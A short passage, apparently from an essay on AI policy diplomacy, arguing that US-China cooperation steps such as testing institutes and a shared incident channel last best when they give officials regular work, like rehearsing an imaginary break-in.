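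Small steps seem to have led to the most further cooperation when they gave officials regular work. The testing institutes have a method to improve and another test to run. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons assigned no work, and two years later it had led to no published definition of human control. The incident channel could give officials regular work or go unused. American and Chinese officials could rehearse an imaginary break-in every few months without revealing real secrets, and they would soon learn whether they agreed on what counted as an incident and who should respond.
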